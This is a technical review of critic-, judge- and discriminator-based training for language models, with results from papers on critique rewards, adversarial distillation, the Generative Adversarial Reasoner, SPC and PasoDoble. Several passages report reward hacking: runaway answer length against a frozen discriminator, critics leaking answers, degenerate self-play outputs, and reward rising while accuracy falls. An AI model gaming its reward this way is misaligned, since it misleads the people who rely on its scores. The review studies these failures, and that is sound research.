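### When there is no answer key

Stories and research reports have no single right answer, so Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, replaced the answer key with a larger language model, gpt-oss-120B, as judge. The judge reads the request, draft, critique and revision. It rates whether the critique is sound, whether the generator followed it, whether the revision improved on the point criticised, and whether both texts stayed true to the request. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which becomes the critic's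 reward.

Rating only the revision would reward a critique that the generator ignored, while rating only the critique would reward advice that the generator can't carry out. For one martial-arts story, a 32B critic suggested redesigning the symbolism, motives and climax together, while an 8B critic suggested adding a former rival and giving the mentor a bigger role. The judge rated the 32B model's critique higher (9.00 to 8.33), but the 8B generator followed the 8B critic's suggestions much more closely (8.75 to 3.50).

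Kim and colleagues also measured the effect of revising without useful criticism, a control missing from *Critique-RL*. All the revisions below start from the same Qwen3-8B drafts, which scored 72.33 out of 100 on WritingBench.

| Feedback given to the generator | Gain |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | +1.01 |
| The trained critic's comments on a different draft | +0.55 |
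| Untrained gpt-oss-120B critic | +1.49 |
| Critic rewarded for better revisions only | +2.11 |
| Critic trained on the full score | +2.78 |

About a third of the best gain requires no critique, and most of the rest depends on comments specific to the draft.

A model judge can reward its own preferences. Claude Opus 4.8 independently scored 800 of the revisions and agreed with gpt-oss-120B on 77.9% of the pairs that neither judge scored as a tie. This makes it less likely that the reward reflects the quirks of one judge, but doesn't rule out a bias that both share. In a small experiment on news summaries, Xi and colleagues used a reward model instead of an answer key. The average score rose from 19.69 to 20.81, but the same reward model produced both the training signal and the final score.

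### Does the critic just pass on the answer?

A critic rewarded only for correct revisions can succeed by solving the problem itself and telling the generator the answer. The revision may be correct, but the critic is then a second solver, and a user could ask it directly.

The safeguards against giving away the solution are fairly weak. CTRL's prompt forbids direct solutions, and Tang and colleagues removed critiques that risked revealing the solution from their fine-tuning data, but neither reward penalises leaks. One of CTRL's sample critiques contains no code but still gives a complete method for solving the problem. The task is to decide whether numbers can be placed in a circle to match a list of which neighbours are equal and which are not. The critic recommends grouping the positions that must be equal, then checking that no two positions that must differ are in the same group.

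Two comparisons suggest that critics do more than supply their own answers. CTRL's critic raised GPT-4o's pass rate on CodeContests from 20.6% to 25.5% over five rounds, although the model the critic was built from solves only 7.9% of the problems by itself. Xie and colleagues don't report how many the critic can solve after training. On the MATH benchmark, the 7B generator trained directly on right answers scored 49.8%, while the untrained generator with its critic scored 58.4%. If reinforcement learning had merely turned the critic into a better solver of the same kind, the pair should have had a much smaller lead. But SCoRe, a method that trains one model to correct itself, reached 56.5%, so using a separate critic scored only about two points higher than self-correction.

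Neither comparison measures how often a critique contains the answer. Xi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 600 critiques that led to a successful repair, and it rated 93.3% of them high-quality, but a critique that gives away the answer could also earn a high rating.

*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a model to rewrite questions for a solver, and subtracts a penalty from its reward if the rewrite makes the correct answer too much easier for a judge model to predict. A similar penalty for a critic would need a generous threshold, since any good critique makes the right answer more predictable. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) instead keeps a critique only if the revision is correct and the critique passes a check for relevance and usefulness.

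### Using the critic with another generator

A critic learns which comments work on the generator it trains with, and those comments may not work as well on another model. CTRL's critic helped GPT-4o on CodeContests but did less well on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems. One round of critique raised GPT-4o's LiveCodeBench score from 32.3% to 33.4%, while the untrained version of the critic raised it to 35.4%.

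The 7B critic from *Critique-RL* raised a 72B generator's score from 79.1% to 80.3% on 500 MATH problems, and from 21.4% to 23.5% on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems. On TheoremQA, the critic's verdicts were right only 46.6% of the time, while rejecting every draft would have been right 78.6% of the time. The critic evidently approved far too many wrong answers on these unfamiliar problems.

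Kim and colleagues tested the match more directly. They trained three critics from the same starting weights, each with a different generator. For each critic, they collected revisions that the judge preferred to the original drafts, then trained Qwen3-8B to favour the revisions. The scores are for what the model writes unaided after this training.

| Generator the critic trained with | Gain in points | WritingBench score |
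|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B itself | 3.63 | 75.96 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.75 | 75.08 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.29 | 74.62 |

Much of what a critic learns transfers to other generators, since even the worst-matched critic provided 63% of the best gain. But the untrained gpt-oss-120B critic led to a score of 75.41, higher than with either mismatched critic. A user who can't train a critic for a particular generator may therefore do better with a large general model.

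### Two models with the same aim

If a generator keeps learning and its critic does not, the critic's feedback eventually becomes outdated. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) addresses this in agents by updating both models together. Kim and colleagues alternate between training the critic on the current generator's drafts and training the generator on the resulting revisions. Three such rounds raised the WritingBench score to 76.72, compared with 75.96 for training each model once on the same total number of examples.

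The alternation resembles GAN training, but the critic gets a higher reward when the generator writes a better revision, so their objectives don't conflict. The verdict reward in *Critique-RL* doesn't create a conflict either, because the critic gets the same reward for approving a right draft as for rejecting a wrong one. When the generator is fixed, the critic also trains toward a fixed target, so the two models can't oscillate in response to each other as a GAN's generator and discriminator do.

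A weakness of cooperation is that if the judge overrates long or ornate prose, both models are rewarded for producing it, and neither gains by exposing the mistake. Tests and answer keys limit this risk in code and mathematics, but writing needs a separate check. Kim and colleagues had three people compare texts for 50 writing prompts without knowing which system wrote them. On 36 prompts, the majority preferred the generator from the alternating procedure, and on 5 they preferred the one trained in a single stage.

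## A GAN for language models: learning to pass for a stronger model

Unlike the cooperating pair that Kim and colleagues trained, the two networks in a GAN compete. Researchers have been trying to train text generators this way since the mid-2010s. The first obstacle was that text consists of separate words.

### Why the gradient stops at a word

An image generator learns from the discriminator's gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the score. If making a pixel slightly brighter would raise the score, training adjusts the generator's weights to brighten it. A language model chooses words from a fixed vocabulary, which has no word slightly different from "cat" in the direction the gradient indicates.

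Sampling also breaks the chain of derivatives. Suppose a small change in the weights raises the probability of "cat" from 0.30 to 0.31. With the same random number, the program almost always draws the same word, so the discriminator receives the same sentence and returns the same score. The derivative of the score with respect to the weights is therefore zero nearly everywhere.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, avoided the problem with REINFORCE, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. They treated the discriminator's score as a reward R(y) for the sentence y and used the identity

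∇E[R(y)] = E[R(y) · ∇log p_θ(y)]

Computing the right-hand side requires only the score's value and the gradient of the generator's log-probability, which changes smoothly with the generator's weights. This is called a policy gradient because, in reinforcement learning, the model that chooses actions is called a policy.

A discriminator that scores only finished sentences doesn't show how much each word contributed to the score. So after each word, SeqGAN had the generator complete the sentence several times and averaged the scores of the completions. If three completions score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the latest word gets a reward of 0.4. SeqGAN first trained the generator with ordinary likelihood training, which raises the probability of each next word in real text, and then alternated between training the generator and training the discriminator.

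### How the early text GANs lost

Yu and colleagues reported that SeqGAN beat likelihood training, and several similar systems followed. In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) traced the apparent progress to the way these papers measured it. In SeqGAN's synthetic test, a fixed network with random weights stands in for the true source of the text, and a generator scores well if that network assigns its sentences a high probability. A generator would therefore score well even if it only repeated one very probable sentence.

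Caccia and colleagues showed this with temperature, a number α that divides a model's raw word scores before they become probabilities. Lowering α concentrates the output on the most likely words and requires no training.

| Generator | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| LeakGAN, a later text GAN | 7.04 |
| Likelihood training, α = 1 | 9.40 |
| Likelihood training, α = 0.4 | 5.50 |
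| Likelihood training, α = 0.001 | 4.58 |

The winning model in the last row writes almost the same sentence every time. For a fairer test, Caccia and colleagues ran each model at many temperatures and measured the quality and variety of its text. At every level of variety, likelihood training gave better quality than the GANs trained by reinforcement learning, although the team had tried 300 configurations of its own GAN and only a sixth as many for likelihood training. Most of the official GAN programs they tried were also prone to extreme mode collapse.

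SeqGAN started from random weights and wrote sentences without a prompt. A GAN that starts from a capable language model has much less to learn.

### A student, a teacher and a discriminator

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to distillation, the training of a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, which outsiders can query for text without seeing its weights or word probabilities. With such a teacher, the usual method is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers, so the student never learns from its own answers, including their typical mistakes.

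Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), makes the student the generator and the teacher's answers the reference data. The discriminator D is a copy of the student with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. It gives no reasons, so GAD has no critique loop, and after training the student answers alone. The objective is

max over G, min over D of E[−log σ(D(y_t) − D(G(x)))]

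Here x is a prompt, y_t is the teacher's answer, G(x) is the student's answer, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into a probability. This discriminator compares two answers to the same prompt, whereas the original GAN's discriminator evaluates each sample alone. The expression inside the average is the Bradley–Terry loss, a standard loss for learning from pairwise preferences.

Suppose the discriminator gives the teacher's answer a score of 2.0 and the student's 0.5. The difference of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of σ(1.5) = 0.82 that the first answer is the teacher's, and the loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. The discriminator's update widens the gap. If the scores moved to 2.1 and 0.4, the loss would fall to 0.17. If the scores were equal, the loss would be ln 2, or 0.69.

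The student's update uses only the scores of its own answers. Chi and colleagues draw eight answers per prompt, but four are enough for an example. As in CTRL, an answer's advantage measures how far its score is above or below the group's average.

| Student's answer | Discriminator's score | Loss against the teacher's 2.0 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.29 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.20 | +0.45 |
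| C | 0.1 | 0.14 | −0.45 |
| D | −0.3 | 0.10 | −1.34 |

Training makes answers A and B more probable and C and D less probable. B becomes more probable even though it scored well below the teacher's answer, because it scored above the student's average.

The full procedure has two stages.

1. For one pass through the data, fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers and train the discriminator to score those answers above the student's. This is the warm-up.
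2. For two more passes, draw eight student answers to each prompt, score them, update the student with their advantages, and update the discriminator on the eight pairs.

The data consisted of about 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Training a student with 14 billion parameters took about 30 hours on 16 H100 processors.

The warm-up matters a great deal, as runs with Qwen2.5-7B show. "Other tests" is the average over three sets of prompts from different sources.

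| Training | Chatbot prompts | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD, no warm-up for the student | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| GAD, no warm-up for the discriminator | 49.0 | 47.7 |

Chi and colleagues suggest that an unprepared student is too easy to tell from the teacher, while an unprepared discriminator gives the student too little useful feedback. With an unprepared discriminator, adversarial training didn't improve on fine-tuning. A stronger discriminator didn't help either. A 3B student's score on the chatbot prompts fell from 48.9 to 47.8 when it trained against a 7B discriminator instead of a 3B one.

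### Close to the teacher, according to GPT-4o

To produce these scores, GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each prompt, then rated that answer and the student's from 1 to 10. The score is the student's rating as a percentage of the two ratings combined, so 50 means the student matched GPT-4o.

| Chatbot prompts | Before | Fine-tuning | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
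| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7. The differences in rating are small. If GPT-4o's reference answer gets an 8, a score of 50.6 means a rating of about 8.2, and 52.1 means about 8.7. On the three other sets of prompts, fine-tuning lowered the 14B student's average score from 49.5 to 49.1, while GAD raised it to 51.0.

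GPT-4o also helped choose which version of each model to report. Chi and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and picked the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those with answers of acceptable length. GAD's second stage alone produced about 32 checkpoints, and the best of 32 noisy scores is likely to be somewhat inflated by luck. This affects the comparison with the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, which had only one version, more than the comparison between GAD and fine-tuning, where they chose checkpoints for both methods in the same way.

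A student that imitates its teacher perfectly would only match the teacher's score, so the 14B model's 52.1 probably reflects something besides imitation, possibly the length of its answers. Its answers to the chatbot prompts averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher and 322 for the same model before training, and the judge's instructions list "level of detail" among the qualities to reward. But length can't be the whole explanation for high scores. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) modified the method so that a 3B student averaged 328 tokens, and that student still outscored the GAD version under a different judge.

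Human annotators also preferred GAD's answers. In almost all comparisons with the original and fine-tuned models, they chose GAD more than 50% of the time and the other model less than 30%.

In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) trained two of the same students again and used three other judges. The table gives GAD's lead over fine-tuning, averaged over all four sets of prompts.

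| GAD's lead (points) | GPT-4o, original paper | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

GAD stayed ahead under every judge, though one lead was tiny. Cui and colleagues tested smaller students, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and found GAD ahead in 14 of 16 comparisons. They also used IFEval, in which a program checks whether an answer obeys its instructions. By the strict count, GAD scored 54.3% and fine-tuning 54.6% with a 1.5B student, while GAD scored 68.4% and fine-tuning 66.9% with a 3B student. These figures may understate GAD's performance, because both teams were proposing improvements to it and had no reason to tune the original as carefully as their own versions.

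All these tests score one answer per prompt, so they would not reveal a loss of variety. Caccia and colleagues found the same weakness in the evaluation of early text GANs. In a toy experiment by Chi and colleagues, the GAD student concentrated on some of the teacher's kinds of output, while the fine-tuned student's output was spread over all of them. Chi and colleagues regard this concentration as an advantage, and it may be one for a small model that can't do everything its teacher does.

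### A frozen discriminator and a moving one

Chi and colleagues tested whether the discriminator has to keep learning by training one for two passes over a warmed-up student's answers and then freezing it. A student trained against this frozen discriminator began reward hacking after about 300 steps, producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. Ordinary GAD ran for thousands of steps without this problem.

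The frozen discriminator had learned to separate the teacher's answers from those of one early student. Its training included no student that wrote 1,300-token answers, so nothing ensured that it would give such answers a low score. GAD keeps updating the discriminator on the student's new answers, which lowers their scores if they are unlike the teacher's. The 14B student's longer answers show that this correction is incomplete.

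Continued learning brings back the instability of GANs. Ma and colleagues tracked the discriminator's accuracy, meaning how often it scored the teacher's answer above the student's newest one. In one run of GAD, accuracy fell below 50% six times, reaching a low of 41%. At those points the discriminator scored the student's answer higher more often than not, so its scores were a poor guide to the teacher's behaviour. They replaced half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from recent steps, so that it would not forget the student's earlier faults. With this change, accuracy fell below 50% only once, and average scores rose by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD.

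Cui and colleagues identified another weakness. For a given average score, the pairwise loss is lowest when the student's answers all get the same score, because the loss curve is convex. In the example above, the four answers have an average score of 0.3 and an average loss of 0.181. If the discriminator gave all four answers 0.3, the loss would fall to 0.168. But identical scores give every answer an advantage of zero, and nearly identical scores let small random differences decide which answers become more likely. In a full run with a 3B student, about 8.5% of the groups had a score spread below 15% of the overall spread at that step.

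A developer may be able to avoid these problems by leaving out the discriminator. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected one answer per prompt from the untrained student and, after a warm-up, trained the student directly to prefer the teacher's answers to these old ones. SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test, by 0.9 points on average. Training a 7B student took about 4 hours, compared with 40 for GAD on the same hardware. Chen and colleagues copied GAD's scores from the original paper instead of running both methods side by side, so the small lead in quality is less certain than the saving in time.

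SODA's rejected answers stay fixed, like the frozen discriminator, but the student doesn't generate new answers to get a higher score. That probably explains why SODA worked when training against the frozen discriminator failed. Replacing the rejected answers with newer ones during training lowered the 3B Qwen student's score from 49.2 to 48.5 or 47.8, depending on when Chen and colleagues did it. They attribute the drop to the shrinking difference in quality between the student and the teacher. The method therefore suits students that are clearly weaker than their teacher.

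### Resemblance and correctness

Ma and colleagues prove that the best possible discriminator for the pairwise loss gives an answer y to a prompt x the score

r(x, y) = log [τ(y | x) / q(y | x)] + c(x)

where τ is the probability that the teacher gives this answer, q is the probability that the student does, and c(x) is the same for all answers to the prompt. The ratio is also what determines the optimal score in the original GAN. Whether the answer is true appears nowhere in the formula.

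Suppose the teacher repeats a popular mistake in 80% of its answers to a question, the student makes it in 40%, and both are otherwise right. Leaving out the constant, the wrong answer scores ln(0.8/0.4) = 0.69 and the right one scores ln(0.2/0.6) = −1.10. Training therefore pushes the student towards the mistake, and the two scores become equal only when the student is also wrong 80% of the time. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers would have a similar effect, so this problem is not specific to the adversarial method.

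A real discriminator is also far from the ideal one. It starts as a copy of the student and has no search engine or answer key, so it may be unable to tell a wrong date from a right one. Tone, structure and length are easier to recognise, and a student can earn a higher reward by imitating them without learning any facts. Chi and colleagues describe GAD as capturing the teacher's "global stylistic characteristics". Their evaluation can't separate style from accuracy, because GPT-4o combines helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail in one rating.

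Resembling the teacher is still a useful goal when the teacher is right much more often than the student, as GPT-5-Chat presumably is compared with a 3B model. It is least useful on questions the teacher gets wrong, where the student needs something other than the teacher's text to learn what is correct. In mathematics, a developer can add a check of the final answer to the discriminator's reward.

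## Adversarial rewards tied to checked answers: the Generative Adversarial Reasoner

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, trained a generator on mathematics problems with two rewards, one from an answer key and one from a discriminator trained alongside the generator. Their main generator is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the discriminator is the 1.5B model from the same series. After training, the generator answers without the discriminator.

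### Scoring a solution in slices

The discriminator judged whole solutions unreliably, since they can run to thousands of tokens. A program therefore cuts each solution at line breaks and at words such as "Wait" or "Therefore", then joins neighbouring pieces until a new thought begins or the slice reaches 320 tokens. For each slice, the discriminator writes a short analysis, a yes-or-no verdict on whether the reasoning is sound, and a reason. The generator never reads these comments, so there is no critique loop. It receives only the reward

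R_gen = λ₁·R_m + λ₂·R_s

where R_m is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise, and R_s is the share of slices judged sound. Both weights are 1. If 7 of 10 slices are sound and the answer is right, the reward is 1 + 0.7 = 1.7. With a wrong answer, it would be 0.7.

With these weights, a right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 1, so the discriminator can never rank a wrong answer above a right one. Its scores matter most when the generator's attempts at a problem are all right or all wrong, because the generator would learn nothing from the answer key alone.

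In one example, the generator claimed that every odd number and every multiple of 4 equals a² − b² for some positive integers a and b. The discriminator answered "no" because 4 would require b = 0. It accepted the claim about odd numbers, although 1 fails for the same reason. The verdict was still right, and the reward depends only on the verdict.

Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition depended on slice length. It was 61.0% to 61.5% with slices of 320 to 800 tokens, but 57.4% with 160 tokens and 56.5% with 1,120. Liu and colleagues suggest that short slices often contain no error and very long ones nearly always contain at least one, so the verdicts vary too little for the discriminator to learn much from them.

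### What the discriminator earns

The discriminator's reward also has two parts:

R_dis = λ₃·R_d + λ₄·R_a

R_d = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x))]

R_d is the value function of the original GAN, with slices of DeepSeek-R1's reference solutions as the real data and the generator's slices as the fake data. R_a is the share of verdicts that agree with the answer key. A verdict of "sound" agrees if the final answer is right, and "unsound" agrees if it is wrong. In the example where 7 of 10 slices are judged sound, R_a is 0.7 if the answer is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. The weights are λ₃ = 1 and λ₄ = 0.5.

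The same score thus represents both where a slice came from and whether it is sound. When the generator reasons well, R_d rewards a low score because the generator wrote the slice, while R_a rewards a high one because the answer is right. If a certain kind of slice is equally common in both sources, R_d alone is highest at D = 0.5. Adding R_a, with D as the probability of a "sound" verdict, moves the best score only slightly, to 0.56 if such slices always lead to right answers and to 0.44 if they always lead to wrong ones.

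Neither part measures soundness directly, because a right answer can follow a faulty slice and the reference slices also contain faults. Before the joint training, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the discriminator on slices of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, half labelled "yes" and half "no" by OpenAI's o4-mini. R_d treats both kinds as worth imitating.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) avoids some of this conflict. Its discriminator's score counts only if the answer passes a correctness check, and the discriminator trains only on answers that pass. It therefore learns how correct model answers differ from human ones, rather than how to judge correctness.

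### Where the gain comes from

The table breaks down the 7B generator's improvement. Each row below the second keeps the answer key's reward and adds a discriminator's score.

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Answer key only (ordinary reinforcement learning) | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| Fixed critic, no special training | 56.7 | 40.4 |
| Fixed discriminator, fine-tuned on slices | 58.6 | 42.0 |
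| Co-trained discriminator, R_a only | 59.4 | 42.8 |
| Co-trained discriminator, R_d only | 60.2 | 43.3 |
| Co-trained discriminator, both rewards | 61.3 | 44.3 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for 2.3 of the 7.3 points gained on AIME 2024, the fixed fine-tuned discriminator for another 2.3, and co-training for 2.7. On AIME 2025, the three steps add 2.7, 1.3 and 2.3 points. Co-training therefore provides a little over a third of the gain on each test.

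Only part of that third comes from the opposed reward. On AIME 2024, R_d alone adds 1.6 points to the fixed discriminator's result, and it adds 1.9 points when R_a is already present. R_a adds 0.8 points alone and 1.1 points when R_d is already present.

Each AIME test has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, more than any of these steps. The scores are averaged over three training runs with ten samples each, which reduces the effect of luck but doesn't broaden the set of problems. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is reasonably fair on computation, since training took 19 hours, against 16 for ordinary reinforcement learning.

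An 8B Llama generator rose from 43.7% to 53.7% on AIME 2024, and the 7B model rose from 37.4% to 43.6% on the programming test LiveCodeBench. Both gains are relative to the model's starting point, so they include whatever improvement ordinary reinforcement learning would have achieved.

The fixed discriminator did not lead to reward hacking, unlike the frozen one in Chi and colleagues' distillation experiments. This may be because the reward also depended on the answer key, so a wrong answer that fooled the discriminator could never score higher than a right one.

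### Training without a final answer

Liu and colleagues also tried training without the answer reward. The generator stopped after three slices, before reaching an answer, and its only reward was the discriminator's score. The generator reached 57.7% on AIME 2024 after 6 hours of training, compared with 56.3% after 16 hours of ordinary reinforcement learning. They suggest using this method for proofs and other work that is hard to check automatically.

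The run still had outside information. R_a can't be computed for these unfinished solutions because they have no final answer, and the paper doesn't specify which of the discriminator's rewards remained. If R_d remained, the discriminator was still learning from DeepSeek-R1's slices. If the run began with the usual fine-tuning, the discriminator had also learned from o4-mini's verdicts. The result therefore looks closer to distillation from stronger models than to learning without labels. The 1.4-point lead also amounts to less than half a problem.

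Another experiment suggests how much a generator can learn about style from such a discriminator. Liu and colleagues trained a discriminator to distinguish the reasoning of Google's Gemini from DeepSeek-R1's, then trained a generator against it, again on three slices. Human experts could tell the generator's slices from Gemini's 82.3% of the time before this training and 55.9% of the time afterwards, which is close to guessing.

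Longer training without an answer key may also be risky. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a generator trained on an evaluator's verdicts improved at first, but later its accuracy dropped sharply while its reward kept rising. Including known answers for 1% of the prompts prevented this drop in accuracy. The experiment did not use an adversarially trained discriminator, which might remain reliable for longer.

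### Planting errors for a critic to find

The Generative Adversarial Reasoner keeps the generator and discards the discriminator, but an adversarial game can also train a better critic. *SPC* (Self-Play Critic; Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B against each other. The "sneaky generator" rewrites a correct step of a solution so that it contains an error, and the critic judges the step and explains its verdict. If the critic misses a real error, it gets −1 and the sneaky generator gets +1. If the critic catches the error, the rewards are reversed.

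The sneaky generator could cheat by making harmless changes, which a good critic would approve. To prevent this, a third model, the solver, completes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The change counts as an error only if the solver reaches the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. This rule excludes errors that the solver can recover from, and it could count a correct but unhelpful step as an error if the solver always fails from there.

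The check also improved the sneaky generator. Without a penalty for failed attempts, the share of its changes that defeated the solver fell from 21.5% before the game to 12.1%. With the penalty, the share rose to 33.6% after two rounds. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) describes a similar problem in a game where one model invents false claims and another detects them. The first model learned to give meaningless answers or refuse, even after the developers added checks that the claims were false.

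The next table shows how often the critic judged a step correctly on three human-labeled sets. Half the steps are wrong, so guessing would score 50%.

| Correct verdicts (%) | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 70.8 | 71.0 | 54.9 |
| After round 1 | 76.8 | 72.8 | 58.8 |
| After round 2 | 77.7 | 75.8 | 60.5 |

The second round of training worked only when the sneaky generator played against the original critic. After round 1, the generator fooled the new critic just 13.2% of the time, and training on those games lowered the ProcessBench score to 72.0%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues instead trained on games against the original critic, which the generator fooled 32.5% of the time.

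The game required no new human labels of individual steps, but both models' initial training relied on such labels. GPT-4 helped write their first training examples, and human labels were used to filter about 21,800 critiques for the critic.

A solver writes one step at a time and rewrites any step the critic rejects, up to five times. This raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 14.4% to 17.7%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score on the same test fell from 53.8% to 52.6%, though it gained 4.6 points on MATH500.

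Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, used a program to decide whether a planted error is real. The program compares the altered step with a reference solution, checking the names, the numbers, the order of operations and the similarity of the text. This takes less compute than running a solver many times, but it may misclassify an unusual correct step as an error.

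### One model sets problems for another

In PasoDoble, the method that Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, introduced, one model invents the problems and another solves them. The first, the proposer, reads a passage of mathematical text and writes a question with an answer. The solver tries the question six times and earns 1 whenever it matches the proposer's answer. If p is the share of matches, the proposer earns

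R = 1.1 − p + 0.2·d

where d measures how different the question is from recent ones. The reward is zero if p is 0.2 or less, or if d is below 0.3. With d = 0.9, a question that the solver matches five times out of six earns 0.45, and one it matches twice earns 0.95. A single match earns nothing, so the most profitable questions are those the solver gets right two times in six.

The threshold on p keeps out many questions with wrong answers, since a solver rarely reproduces a wrong answer by chance. The passage also helps the proposer write correct answers. But "valid" only means that the two models sometimes agree on a question's answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared samples with GPT-5 mini's answers, 73% of the answers used to train the solver matched, compared with 31% of those at or below the threshold. If GPT-5 mini was right, about a quarter of the training questions rewarded the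 solver for a wrong answer.

Before adversarial training, each model trains briefly on about 2,000 examples that larger Qwen models wrote and GPT-5 mini filtered. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Average accuracy (%) | Original model | After preparation | Game, proposer fixed | Game, both learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20.8 | 14.1 | 21.6 | 22.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.8 | 24.6 | 36.1 | 38.3 |
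| Qwen3-4B | 35.3 | 41.5 | 46.8 | 51.2 |

Most of the solver's improvement during the game occurs even when the proposer stays fixed. Training the proposer adds 1.1, 2.2 and 4.4 points. For the 1.7B model, Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the solver's reward with a coin toss for correctly formatted answers. Accuracy still rose from 24.6% to 32.2%, more than half of the full rise to 38.3%. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning to format answers properly, while the rest depends on the proposer's answers being mostly right.

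Rewarding difficulty is also questionable. In *INFUSER*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that a question may be hard because it is ambiguous or has a wrong reference answer. They instead reward the problem-setter if training on its question is expected to improve the solver on a small set of questions with known answers. An 8B problem-setter trained this way gave better results in mathematics and coding than a fixed 32B one.

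In programming and formal mathematics, a program can do the checking. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) has one model plant bugs in software and then repair them, using tests to check each repair. Simple instructions led to superficial one-line bugs. Continuing to generate bugs gave better results than training only on those from earlier rounds. *SWE-growth* (2026) uses separate models to plant and fix bugs, and has a fixed teacher model attempt each repair too. *GAR*, an unrelated method with the same abbreviation as the Generative Adversarial Reasoner, trains a problem-setter and a prover in a formal language such as Lean, where a program can check every proof.

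### How opposed are the rewards?

All four games in the next table combine opposed rewards with something that limits the opposition.

| Game | Where the rewards conflict | What limits the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Generative Adversarial Reasoner | The generator gains from "sound" verdicts, and R_d favours low scores for its slices | When the answer is right, R_a favours "sound" verdicts |
| SPC | A real error earns one player +1 and the other −1 | A harmless change costs the sneaky generator a point |
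| Juneja and colleagues | An undetected error earns the generator +1 and costs the critic 1 | A detected error earns the critic +1 but costs the generator nothing |
| PasoDoble | The proposer earns more when the solver fails more often | The proposer earns nothing if the solver almost always fails |

Zhang and colleagues call their game "(partially) zero-sum", and Juneja and colleagues call theirs "general-sum", meaning that the players' rewards don't always add up to the same total. The opposition has to be limited because a fully opposed player could win by posing impossible problems or presenting correct work as errors. The generator in a GAN can't win this way because it has no control over the real data.

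Limiting the conflict doesn't guarantee that training will be stable. Juneja and colleagues add penalties that keep each model close to its starting point, and prove that an idealised version of their game converges, but they don't claim that their actual training finds the equilibrium. *Right in the Right Way*, like Ma and colleagues, trains the discriminator on a mix of old and new answers. It also updates the discriminator only when the discriminator's accuracy falls below a threshold, so that it doesn't become too strong.

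Models trained toward the same goal can also fail. *V₁* (2026) trains a solver and a verifier together using test results. Without safeguards, the verifier learned to give every solution a middling score, and training the verifier on pairs of wrong solutions could lead the solver to submit empty solutions.

### From small models to large ones

The mathematics games described here trained models of at most 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues report that PasoDoble's gains grow with model size, and they do when measured from the original models (1.8, 11.4 and 16.0 points for the three in the table). The gains don't rise steadily when measured from the models after preparation (8.5, 13.6 and 9.7 points), so the larger models may have benefited more from the preparation. Performance also levelled off after a few hundred training steps, and there was no clear gain on the science test GPQA.

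A small critic can help a much larger solver. Juneja and colleagues used their 8B critic to check the steps of GPT-OSS-120B. The pair scored 89.4% on OlympiadBench, compared with 84.3% for the best alternative they list for that solver. On MATH500, the pair scored 0.2 points lower than the best alternative. The large model did not take part in the adversarial training, so these results don't show that such training would improve it.

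Training a large generator this way may also require a large discriminator. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a generator and a judge together using only reference samples. Larger judges consistently learned better rewards, and on some tasks the judge had to be much larger than the generator to match training with checked answers. Liu and colleagues trained a 7B generator with only a 1.5B discriminator, but they also used checked answers.
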